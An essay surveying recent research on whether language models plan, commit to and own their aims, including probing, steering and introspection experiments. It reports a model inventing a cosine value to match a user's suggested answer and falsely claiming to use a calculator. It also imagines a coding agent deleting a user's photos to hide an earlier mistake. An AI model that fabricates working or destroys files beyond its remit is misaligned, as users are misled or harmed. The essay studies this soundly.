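Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, offer a proof that the difficulty comes from the chat format. In Hangman, one player picks a word and the other guesses its letters. Suppose the board shows two unknown letters followed by "zz", so the word could be "jazz" or "fuzz", and the next guess is J. The correct reply is yes for "jazz" and no for "fuzz", but a model that sees only the conversation gets the same input either way, so it is just as likely to say yes in either case. It therefore can't reliably stick to the word it was supposed to have picked.

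The proof doesn't rule out a model that always picks "jazz" when someone opens the game with certain words, stores that choice in its activations and reads it back later, as Claude does with "rabbit". Such a model would be consistent without revealing the word to the guesser. Attention makes this possible, but the experiments suggest that models rarely do it. Luo and colleagues removed the randomness from the choosing model's output wherever they could, and the target word still changed.

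Baldelli and colleagues tested consistency by stopping each game of Hangman after four turns and copying the conversation several times. In one copy, they asked for the secret word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word that fitted the board. A consistent player would confirm only the word it had revealed in the first copy. In a second, more practical game, the model played a patient with a hidden illness and a medical student asked about symptoms. Each of the four open models played each game 50 times. Without private memory, the models were consistent in only 2 to 12 per cent of Hangman games and 2 to 26 per cent of diagnosis games.

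Reasoning models can write the secret word in their hidden reasoning, but the usual chat interface discards that reasoning between turns. Baldelli and colleagues documented the same failure at Hangman in ChatGPT (GPT-5.1), Gemini (Gemini 3) and Claude (Sonnet 4.5).

Hidden reasoning helps a great deal when the whole task fits into it. Huang and colleagues had models imagine four numbers and follow instructions for copying, moving and discarding them, as in a magician's trick. If a model follows the steps correctly, the last number left matches one it set aside earlier. Among models that answered directly, the best succeeded in 26 per cent of trials and most in under 6 per cent. Among reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in every trial and o3-mini in 97 per cent, though o4-mini succeeded in only 36 per cent. Reasoning models can write down the four numbers and update them, which Huang and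 colleagues call an "architectural bypass" because the models keep track of the numbers in their notes instead of their activations.

Their other game suggests that missing memory isn't the only problem. They asked GPT-4o to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, for instance by weight. It finished without contradicting itself in 13.5 per cent of games. Reminding it of the object at every step raised this only to 21 per cent, so many of the contradictions came from bad comparisons.

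### When a reasoning model settles on an answer

Reasoning models also make choices that nobody has asked them to hide, such as which answer to give. If a model settles on an answer before it writes any reasoning, and the reasoning doesn't change it, the early choice looks more like a commitment than the secret numbers do.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model would call a tool, such as a search function, or reply without one. Probes on two open reasoning models predicted the decision from the activations just before the reasoning began, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores dropped early in the reasoning and recovered by the end, and the early prediction agreed with the late one over 80 per cent of the time.

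The researchers then steered the models along the direction that separated the two decisions. This reversed between 7 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and the test, while steering along a direction from an unrelated task reversed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool was a volume control. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play the song. When steered, it reasoned that the user might want the volume tool and set the volume to 100.

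Steering pushes the model to change its decision without giving it a reason, and the model often rationalized the new decision in its written reasoning instead of resisting it. That counts against commitment, although a person might not resist either if someone altered her decision directly in her brain. The experiment also doesn't show that the early decision persisted on its own, because the researchers kept adding the steering direction while the model wrote.

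How early a model settles on an answer depends a lot on the task. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compares probes on five small models before any reasoning. The probes scored between 0.988 and 1 on a task about spotting anachronisms, but between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic puzzles, where written reasoning improved the models' answers most. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. The answer was readable early for easy questions that mainly require recall, while the models showed genuine reasoning on difficult science questions.

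Some decisions form late. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies a model that must decide whether to intervene. When the model answered directly, a probe could read its decision almost perfectly from its activations on the prompt. When it reasoned first, the probe did little better than a text classifier until close to the end of the reasoning. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) reports that when two documents conflict, it is easy to read which one a model will follow from its activations around the answer, but in Qwen this is much harder at the end of the prompt.

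Probes can also pick up a word the model is about to write rather than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several possible answers and probed its activations just before it mentioned a wrong one. The probe identified the upcoming word 96.6 per cent of the time but the final answer only 22.1 per cent of the time, close to the chance rate of 18.6 per cent. With Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, the final answer was much easier to read than the next answer it mentioned, and Han and colleagues couldn't determine what caused the reversal. Their warning applies less directly to Esakkiraja and colleagues, whose early probe is used before the model has written anything. But that probe might still respond to a feature of the request, such as the lack of a suitable tool, rather than a decision.

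### Settled, or just finished?

Besides using probes, researchers can find out when a model settles on an answer by interrupting its reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning after each sentence, asked for an immediate answer and recorded how confident the model was. They tested three open models on mathematics, logic and science questions, excluding those the model already got right without reasoning. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, and the answer then stayed the same. Gemma-4-26B often reached this point after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. The models continued to express doubts and check their work after the boundary, but this had almost no effect on the answer.

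This looks like Holton's distinction between thinking about a resolution and reopening it. To test how firm the model's answer was, Scalena and colleagues randomly changed numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition mathematics. When they changed a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in 95 per cent of runs. When they cut the reasoning off at the boundary and changed a fifth of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer in 61 per cent. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 72 and 27 per cent.

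The answer therefore resists disturbance once the model has reached it. But a random wrong digit is more like a typo than an argument, and ignoring it may be sensible. The test doesn't show whether the model would change its answer if the later text correctly proved it wrong, so the result is consistent with either inertia or commitment.

When the answer is already on the page, a model may also resist change simply by copying that answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) distinguishes how models generate reasoning from how they read reasoning that is already complete. While generating, its models built up the answer gradually, and they had it after the first step in under 5 per cent of the cases they eventually got right. When they read a finished chain, they mostly copied the answer stated in it and did not follow the steps again.

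These studies measure "commitment" in different ways. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed only from the point where its answer is correct and stays correct. By this standard, models doing arithmetic committed near the end of their reasoning. They could often produce the right answer from the prompt alone, but they didn't always keep it.

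### Keeping to a goal over a long task

Agents that work for hours have more opportunity to lose track of what they were doing, a problem researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured it by comparing agents' behaviour with a neutral baseline, in runs that sometimes exceeded 100,000 tokens. Agents could drift when the environment offered competing goals, or after they had pursued another goal as a means to their own, as when someone takes a job to pay for writing a novel and stops writing. All the agents drifted more when they were under pressure and had to adapt over a long period, though some kept to their goals far better than others.

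Newer agents keep to their goals better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents traded shares to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits. Most of the recent models kept to this goal under pressure. But when they took over from a transcript in which a weaker agent had drifted from the goal, they often continued the drift.

An agent that keeps to its instructions may not need a lasting plan, because the instructions usually remain in the text it reads at every step. The inherited drift is more revealing. The agents had both the original goal and a record of behaviour that departed from it, and many followed the record. Shkolnikov's models also kept to an option that random sampling had picked for them. In both cases, the models continued what the text presented as their earlier choice. Doing so is how a player keeps a secret in a guessing game, but in the trading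 simulation it preserved a mistake that the original instruction gave the agents good reason to correct. By Holton's standard, the agents' persistence was closer to inertia than to commitment.

These studies also measure only departure from a goal, while commitment requires both keeping a goal and dropping it once it no longer applies. An agent that kept maximising profits after the fund had closed would show no drift, but it would fail the second requirement.

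### Plans that the model writes down

A scratchpad or task list can hold a plan that the activations don't. Shanahan and colleagues point out in a footnote that a chatbot could play twenty questions properly if it recorded the object in a hidden monologue. Baldelli and colleagues built agents that do something like this, each with a short private note that had sections for goals and plans, important facts, and current inferences. The program put the note back into the model's input at every turn. In one version, the model decided when to use the note. In the other, which they call a workflow, the program ran a fixed sequence of steps that included updating it.

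| Hangman games with a consistent secret (%) | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private memory | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Full hidden reasoning kept | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Note, model decides when to use it | 50 | 72 | 12 | 78 |
| Note, program runs fixed steps | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

The figures for the two kinds of note come from the simplest method, in which the model rewrites the whole note each time. The notes were usually under 100 tokens, and the full reasoning was about ten times as long. Four existing memory systems that store and retrieve parts of the conversation did no better at Hangman than having no memory, because the secret had never been in the conversation. Notes didn't always help. In the diagnosis game, Qwen3 32B stayed at 20 per cent or below with every kind of note, and without one it had often told the student what the illness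 was.

Huang and colleagues would say that a note doesn't give the network what it lacks. They compare the note to a calculator, which makes arithmetic easy but doesn't make its user better at it. They are right that the note doesn't change the network's own capacity. But Bratman defines commitment by what an intention does in later reasoning, and people also rely on diaries and shopping lists to keep their plans. If a model reads its note, rejects steps that conflict with it and changes it only for a good reason, the note plays much of the role that Bratman describes.

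Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a similar argument about memory in 1998. In their example, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in a notebook that he always carries and trusts. They argue that Otto believed the museum was there even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people. Their argument depends on the notebook being reliably available. Hidden reasoning that the interface deletes after each turn isn't reliably available, but a note that the program returns every time is.

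On this view, the commitment belongs to the system made up of the network, the note and the program that returns it. The table supports this reading. With the same kind of note, Qwen3 32B was consistent in 12 per cent of games when it chose when to use the note and in 92 per cent when the program ran fixed steps. Otto decides for himself to open his notebook, but in the workflow the program makes some of these decisions, so less of the commitment comes from the network.

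Shkolnikov points out that an agent may persist at a task because the surrounding program keeps calling the model, returning error messages and requiring more work until a check succeeds. If the persistence stops without that program, the program caused it. But persistence that continues without the program is weak evidence of intention, because a language model keeps producing text until it generates a token that ends its output.

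Researchers can also edit a written plan without first having to find it in the activations. They could halt an agent partway through a task and add either an irrelevant remark or evidence that one of the planned steps will fail. A committed system would keep its plan after the remark and revise it after the evidence. Researchers would also have to check that the plan guides the work, since a model can write reasoning that has no effect on its answer. Baldelli and colleagues used Hangman to test whether agents' answers stayed consistent with a secret, but the game gives a player no good reason to change the word.

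## Whose aim is it?

Suppose a woman has promised her father that she will take over the family firm. She works toward it for years and turns down other offers, but she still thinks of it as his plan. Her aim lasts and resists change, as Bratman requires, but it seems to lack ownership, meaning whatever makes an aim a person's own rather than one that somebody else gave her.

People can mean at least three things when they call an aim their own: that it started with them (source), that it fits with the rest of what they care about (integration), or that they know about it in a way nobody else can (self-knowledge). The daughter's aim started with her father and fits poorly with her other wishes, but she knows she has it. A network's plan could likewise be its own in one sense and not in another.

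### Source

The user asked Claude for a rhyming couplet, and training gave Claude the ability to write one. So the aim of rhyming may seem to belong to the user, just as a satnav's destination belongs to the driver.

But people take on aims from each other all the time. A pianist in a hotel bar plays "Moon River" because a guest asked for it, and she intends to play it. The guest had the idea, but the pianist took it up and could have refused. Claude also takes up most requests and refuses some.

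The user also left a lot open. A driver types in the destination, but the user never mentioned a rabbit. Nobody told Leela to sacrifice a knight, and the Sokoban network worked out which box to push to which target. If an aim belongs to whatever picked it, these aims belong to the networks. That is a weak sense of ownership, though, since a die also picks a number that nobody asked for.

Training is a harder problem because it explains why the model takes up requests at all. The usual reply is that people don't choose their starting points either. Evolution made the pianist responsive to music, and her parents paid for the lessons. If an aim couldn't be someone's own because it had an earlier cause outside them, people would have no aims of their own.

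The reply shows that an outside origin doesn't disqualify an aim, but two differences remain between the pianist and a network. Evolution had no plans for the pianist. Her parents did, but they could only encourage and forbid, while a company can adjust a network's numbers directly until its outputs score well. The pianist also goes on changing, and after a few years of requests she may come to hate "Moon River", or to play it for pleasure on her day off. A model can change course within a conversation, but the next one starts from the same place because conversations don't change the model's connections, as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

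So the pianist has a chance to make a borrowed aim her own by integrating it after she acquires it, and a deployed model mostly doesn't.

### Integration

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who both crave the drug and take it. One hates his craving and wishes it didn't move him, while the other is glad of it and would want it back if it faded. Frankfurt thought that people have desires about their desires, and that a desire is a person's own if she identifies with it, meaning she wants it to be the one she acts on. So the unwilling addict can truthfully say that the craving isn't really his, although he acts on it.

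Frankfurt called agents with no such higher-order attitudes wantons, and counted young children and animals among them. A wanton can want something and pursue it cleverly. So a language model with no attitudes toward its aims could still have aims, and even intentions, but none of them would be its own in Frankfurt's sense.

The best test case is a plan that researchers implanted. When they injected "green" at the line break, Claude 3.5 Haiku often wrote a line that led up to "green". The plan seems to be the researchers', but the injected state did the same job as "rabbit" in an ordinary couplet. If what a state does settles whose it is, either both plans are Claude's or neither is. A sceptic can argue that "green" plainly isn't Claude's, so "rabbit" isn't either, while someone who thinks "rabbit" is Claude's can argue that "green" is too.

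Philosophers have long argued about similar cases involving people. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagined two professors. Ann works hard because she has come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is equally talented but has other interests, so her dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy and wholeheartedly approves of her devotion. On Frankfurt's account, Beth's new aims are as much her own as Ann's are. Mele thinks they aren't, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise what she values.

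On Mele's view, "rabbit" differs from "green". Claude reached "rabbit" through the sound of "grab it", using the processing it would use for other couplets, while the injection of "green" skipped that processing. But this doesn't make "rabbit" equivalent to Ann's aims. Ann could have thought about whether philosophy deserved her time, and nothing in the couplet experiment shows Claude assessing "rabbit" in that way.

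On Frankfurt's view, we have to ask how the implanted target fits with the model's other aims. When the researchers injected "rabbit" after the line ending in "delight", the new target overrode the aim of writing a rhyme, much as the craving overrides what the unwilling addict wants. Claude did choose earlier words to suit the new target, but the unwilling addict may also plan a careful route to his dealer. Backward planning is therefore poor evidence that a system endorses an aim, though it is good evidence that the system has one.

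An implanted plan can also fit the request. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night." The model planned to end the next line on "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced its internal representation of "fight" with that of "light", the ending became "morning light". The new plan satisfies the request to rhyme as well as the original did, so it is closer to Beth's case. Frankfurt would have no reason to say that "fight" was Claude's and "light" wasn't, while Mele would. The comparison isn't exact. Beth's brainwashers left her alone after changing her values, but the researchers kept the replacement in place at every token, so Claude had no chance to go back to "fight".

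In Derk Pereboom's best-known example, from *Living Without Free Will* (2001), a man called Plum kills a man called White for selfish reasons. In one version, neuroscientists control Plum from moment to moment. In others, they program him at the start of his life, his community strictly trains him to be selfish, or his character has only ordinary causes. Pereboom argues that nobody can draw a principled line between these versions, so Plum is not responsible in any of them. His critics either draw such a line or accept that Plum is responsible even when neuroscientists control him.

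Both sides accept that Plum intends to kill White, but they disagree about whether he is to blame. This suggests that a plan can be an intention even if someone else implanted it. If "green" isn't an intention, it must be because it lacks something else, such as commitment, which the ordinary "rabbit" may lack too. The example doesn't show that "green" is an intention, though, because Pereboom starts with a man who can intend things.

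### Do a model's other preferences push back?

Integration would be easier to recognise if a model sometimes rejected an aim that didn't fit. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for this kind of rejection in models' opinions. They asked models to choose between options such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept only the questions a model answered the same way across seven wordings. Then they wrote part of the model's reply themselves, called a prefill, arguing for one of the two options. In other tests they altered the model's reasoning or an earlier turn of the conversation.

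When researchers inserted reasoning that opposed Claude Opus 4.5's usual preference, the model rejected the inserted position in 48.6 per cent of cases. In one example, the inserted text praises the polish of blockbuster games, and the model then writes about how much it enjoys smaller games and chooses those. In every model tested, the odds of departing from the inserted position were at least 6.5 times higher when it opposed the model's usual preference than when it agreed.

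So the models have preferences stable enough to resist an inserted one, at least some of the time. Wang and colleagues chose trivial questions because a model might reject a harmful prefill merely for being harmful. But a preference for indie games that overrides an inserted preference for blockbusters is only a first-order preference. It doesn't show that the model has a view about which of its preferences should move it to act. Gary Watson, an early critic of Frankfurt, doubted that such a view matters. He asked why a desire about desires should have special authority, since it is just another desire. If he is right, stable preferences that override inserted ones may be as much integration as we should ask for. Claude failed even that test when "rabbit" was injected, because it gave up the rhyme.

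### Knowing without looking

Anscombe noticed that people usually know what they are doing without having to find out. An onlooker has to watch a man's arm to know that he is pumping water, but the man can say so without looking. She thought this kind of knowledge was a mark of intentional action. If he is surprised to learn that he is also making the pump squeak, he isn't doing that intentionally.

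The requirement may be too strong. Donald Davidson gave the example of a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He doesn't know whether he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making ten copies intentionally. Even so, the man knows what he is *trying* to do without looking at the last sheet.

This is hard to test in a language model, because asking a model why it wrote "like" proves very little. It can read its own couplet and suggest that "like" led up to "rabbit", but so could any other reader. Models also give false accounts of themselves. Dehaene and Naccache recall an earlier finding that a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. A useful test has to change something inside the model that isn't visible in the text, then check whether the model's report changes too.

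### "Did you mean to say that?"

Jack Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran such a test on nine released Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1, and on variants trained to refuse less. Lindsey showed each model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer. Lindsey then asked whether the model had said the word intentionally or by accident. The models usually called it an accident.

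A model could reach this verdict in two ways. It could work out whether "bread" was a likely response to the sentence, as any reader could. Or it could use the record, in its activations at the sentence, of what it had been about to say. To find out which it did, Lindsey altered that record by taking the model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread", subtracting the average for 100 other words, and adding the difference to the activations at the sentence, before the word "bread" appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 then said that it had meant to say "bread" and made up a reason why the sentence had brought bread to mind. In the published example, it called its own explanation odd and backed away from it.

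Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentence and word and measured how often the model disowned its answer. The comparisons included trials with no injection and trials with the concept for a different word. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had changed what it read. In Opus 4.1, injecting the matching concept made the model disown its answer less often, but only in a band of layers a little over halfway through the model. Injecting it after the answer, at the question about whether the model had meant it, had no similar effect. Lindsey measured each model's drop against whichever comparison had the lowest rate of disowned answers. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drop, and many of the other models showed a smaller one.

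In a separate task, Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the released models never reported one. Injection worked best about two thirds of the way through the network, where it had no effect on the "bread" test. This suggests the model uses different mechanisms for the two tasks rather than one general ability to look inward. Lindsey used only one or a few prompts for each experiment and calls the ability highly unreliable.

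The "bread" test shows that, in some models, the verdict on whether the model meant to say a word depends on a stored internal state, not just on the text. But that state may not be an intention. Lindsey calls it both the model's earlier prediction of the next word and its prior "intention". Anscombe's detective could do the same check. If he had expected the shopper to buy butter, bread would surprise him, although he never meant to buy anything.

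The "bread" test also concerns a word the model has already written. A woman who has just said the wrong word can tell she didn't mean it because she remembers what she was about to say. The man at the pump knows what he is doing while he does it, and the test doesn't measure that kind of knowledge.

People can be fooled into accepting a choice they didn't make, which weakens the objection that a model with real self-knowledge wouldn't accept a word that somebody else had inserted into its output. Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen the face they had rejected.

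### What the verdict depends on

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found a related effect in the open model Llama-3.1-70B. They used pairs of requests, one vague ("Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting") and one specific ("Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting"). The model had to answer and then say whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. When the researchers began its reply to the vague request with "Haggis is", it usually reported that someone else had written the opening. They then replaced the activations stored at the vague request with those from the specific one. For four of the five topics they tested, the probability that the model reported an inserted opening fell below 1 per cent, and for the fifth it fell to 16 per cent.

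In the reverse test, the model answered the vague request freely, the researchers swapped in the activations for haggis, and the model wrongly reported that someone else had started its answer. This happened in all eight subjects for at least one timing of the swap. The swap worked even after the answer was complete, so the model must compare the answer with the stored activations only when it has to give a verdict.

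G. and Lindsey interpret the stored activations as the model's intention to discuss a topic, but the activations could equally be a record of what the user asked for. The specific request contains the word "haggis", so a model reading its activations would find that the user had asked about haggis. An answer about pizza would then look foreign whatever the model had planned. Lindsey's earlier experiment is less open to this objection, because the sentence did not mention bread and the model could still copy it correctly.

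Models also use cues unrelated to intention when judging whether work is theirs. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised between 9 and 35 per cent of the prefills that Wang and colleagues wrote against its preferences, and it never disowned its own text. With stronger prompting, it recognised 95 per cent of the altered reasoning, but it relied mainly on style. In long programming tasks, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work. Some verdicts changed when the researchers removed hidden formatting tags. Like an editor guessing who wrote an anonymous review, a model that identifies its writing by style relies on a kind of observation that Anscombe's agent doesn't need.

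Objecting to a prefill and recognising one were also largely separate. In 32 to 40 per cent of trials, Opus 4.5 did only one of the two. It could return to its own opinion without identifying the inserted one as foreign, or identify the inserted opinion and go along with it anyway. So a model can have a well-integrated preference without knowing much about where a competing opinion came from, or know where it came from without having a well-integrated preference.

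### Is this introspection?

Other researchers have mostly repeated Lindsey's injected-thoughts task. According to *Latent Introspection* (2026), an open 32-billion-parameter model detected about 40 per cent of injections, with few false alarms, when the prompt explained how it might do so. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also reports detection in large open models, though the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt and the models often named the wrong concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) finds that models use distinct circuits, in different layers, to detect an injection and to name the concept.

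Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, offer a simpler explanation, that the models detect something unusual and guess that it must be an injection. To test this, they left the activations alone in some trials and made the text unusual instead, by telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Claude's pattern in the original task, often reported these trials as injected thoughts. When the researchers let the models answer that the text was responsible, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened.

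This objection applies only partly to the "bread" test. An unrelated concept is as unusual as a matching one, but the matching one reduced disavowals further, so a general sense of strangeness can't explain the result. Singh and colleagues' other requirement, evidence that the model represents its own state *as* its state, is harder to meet. They point out that a simple rule could produce the report "my activations were altered" whenever the activations passed a certain size. Similarly, a circuit could compare the word on the page with the word predicted earlier and produce an apology if they differed, without representing either as something the model had meant.

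This standard is strict, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers have less demanding accounts of introspection. Even Anscombe's man at the pump may not meet it, because she didn't think he knows what he is doing by inspecting an inner state. So a model's failure to inspect its states wouldn't by itself show that it lacks the kind of knowledge she had in mind.

### Plans that a model is ready to put into words

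The man at the pump can answer when someone asks what he is doing. For a network's plan to be its own in this sense, it should at least be available for the model to report. Gurnee and colleagues developed a method for finding representations like this, which they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, it calculates

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the activation at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h_ℓ,t would change h_final,t′. E is the average over tokens and over 1,000 texts, which removes effects specific to a single text. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and passing the result through the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

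When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" ranked high on the lens's list before the model answered. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby. They then split each concept's representation into the part the lens picks out and the rest. The lens's part accounted for 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest.

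Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to a global workspace. In global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience, many specialised processes in the brain run unconsciously, and people become aware of something when it enters a shared space that all these processes can use. The comparison is useful here because the researchers found that much of what Claude computes stays outside the reportable part. When they showed Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the representations, it said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But it kept writing fluent Spanish. Claude also broke lines at the right width, though the character count didn't appear in the lens unless the researchers asked about it.

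The planned "fight" did show up in the lens, which places it closer to the poet's chosen word than to the "bike" that a speaker uses without thinking. However, the lens finds words that the model is likely to say later, so it would be surprising if it missed a planned rhyme. In the same commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues raise a general version of this worry, which is that the lens may collect representations with little in common except that they promote later words. They accept that some representations are available for report and reasoning but aren't yet convinced that these form a single connected stream. That matters for integration as well, since a model can hardly endorse or reject an aim in light of its other aims if the aims aren't connected.

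The rhyme experiment measured what Claude wrote, not what it said about its plan. Researchers could combine it with the sport experiment by stopping the model at the line break, replacing its planned rhyme with "light", and asking which word the next line will end on. If the answer and the line's ending both changed to "light", the model would be reporting the same plan that guides its writing.

Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, describe another experiment, in which Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it and had to name either that country or a different one. Suppressing the representation of France in the later layers of the workspace made Claude less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Dehaene and Naccache take this to be consistent with those layers carrying "the intention to output a given word". Suppressing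 the representation in the earlier layers hardly affected Claude's answers when it was supposed to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid the word. The later representation seems to push toward a word, as Claude's "rabbit" does. The earlier one is closer to an aim that governs other impulses, because the model needs it to hold back a word that it would otherwise say.

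Gurnee and colleagues also compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. When they prefilled the trained model's response with a choice that went against its preferences, the word "BUT" appeared in the lens, although the model didn't go back and argue for the option it preferred. They describe this as an objection that the model doesn't voice, which might make it similar to Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The word could also be a forecast of a turn in the text, since a reader would expect "but" next in a one-sided argument. Suppressing the "BUT" and checking whether the model became more willing to go along with the prefill would help to distinguish these explanations.

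G. and Lindsey describe a view on which the aim may belong to the Assistant, a character the model plays, rather than to the network itself.

Owning an aim usually also involves continuity over time. Years later, the daughter who took over her father's firm can say why she agreed, and may by then think of the plan as hers. Dehaene and Naccache doubt that Claude has any sense of being the same self over time, because it has no lasting memory of its own past. If someone showed it the carrot couplet a month later and asked why it chose "rabbit", the activations that led to the word would be gone, and it would have to work out an answer from the text like any other reader.

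## What planning evidence shows when a model does something wrong

Suppose a coding agent deletes a folder of a user's photographs. It may have mistaken them for temporary files. It may have been clearing a full disk and lost the photographs as a side effect. Or it may have been trying to destroy them, perhaps because the folder contained evidence of an earlier mistake. The same command would need a different remedy in each case. Clearer file names might prevent the error, and a rule about asking first might prevent the side effect, but an agent that was trying to get rid of the folder might find a way around both.

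Interventions look like a good way to tell these cases apart. If the agent misidentified the folder, correcting its representation of the contents should stop the deletion. If the agent was trying to destroy the files, suppressing its representation of their loss should stop it. If the loss was a side effect, suppressing that representation should make little difference, because the agent was choosing its steps to free up space. The last two cases illustrate Bratman's distinction between what people intend and what they foresee, as when a runner knows she will wear down her shoes but doesn't intend to.

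Researchers have come closest to such a test with a much smaller wrong, a line of invented arithmetic.

### Working backward from a suggested answer

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that asked for 5 times the cosine of 23,423. In the prompt, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude can't calculate such a cosine directly, but it wrote out a solution that gave the cosine as 0.8, which multiplied by 5 is 4.

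Nothing in the working looks suspicious. The cosine of 23,423 radians is about 0.755, so 0.8 is believable, although the user's answer is slightly too high.

In the attribution graph for the 0.8, features for "4" came from the user's suggested answer, and features for "5" came from the problem and from Claude's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5". The graph connected these to the output through features for dividing by 5, a group that the researchers labelled "4 / 5 → 0.8", and features that promote the digit 8. Claude had divided the suggested answer by 5 to find a value that would lead back to it. It planned backward from that answer, much as it did when it chose "like" to reach "rabbit".

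When the researchers then suppressed each group of features in Claude itself, the groups further along the graph became less active. Suppressing "4", "5" or the division features moved Claude's number away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the answer the user suggested in the prompt, Claude consistently wrote working that ended at the new answer.

When the problem needed the square root of 0.64, Claude worked out the square root of 64 and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested, though it sometimes second-guessed itself. When it had to find the cosine without a suggested answer, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, though the researchers can't rule out that their method missed one. Claude may have been making an educated guess, since cosines are most often close to 1 or −1.

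### From representing an answer to meaning to mislead

The experiment could support several claims about Claude, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence from the cosine problem |
|---|---|
| Claude represented the suggested answer | Shown: features for "4" were active and affected the output |
| The suggested answer steered the working | Shown: suppressing "4" changed the 0.8, and new suggestions led to new working |
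| Claude represented its working as invented | Not tested |
| Claude meant the user to believe something false | Not tested |

Changing the suggestion gives the best evidence that the answer steered the working, because this test doesn't depend on how the researchers labelled any feature. Someone who thinks that representing a target and steering toward it is enough for intention can say that Claude intended to reach 4. But that intention is about a number, and to mislead someone, Claude would also need an aim about what the user believed.

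Claude may have worked back from 4 to 0.8 without trying to deceive the user. It may have treated the user's answer as probably right and filled in the step it couldn't calculate, or it may have continued the text the way worked solutions usually go, with each line leading to the stated result. The square root problem fits the first explanation fairly well. Claude ignored the user's suggestion when it could do the calculation itself, whereas a model that only wanted to agree would have had the same reason to agree there. But a false step is easier to spot in a simple calculation, so a model trying to deceive might also have ignored the suggestion.

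The graph doesn't show which of these explanations is right. Lindsey and colleagues say they don't know why Claude attended to the suggestion. They guess that features for flattery or using hints were involved, but their method doesn't trace what directs attention, where evidence of a motive would probably have appeared.

Researchers could test for an aim to mislead by telling Claude that the user will check every step with a calculator, or that the user wants to know which steps are guesses. If Claude then admitted that it couldn't find the cosine, we would know that it could have said so earlier, and that its silence depended on what the user would notice or want. If it kept inventing values that the user was certain to catch, deception would be a poor explanation.

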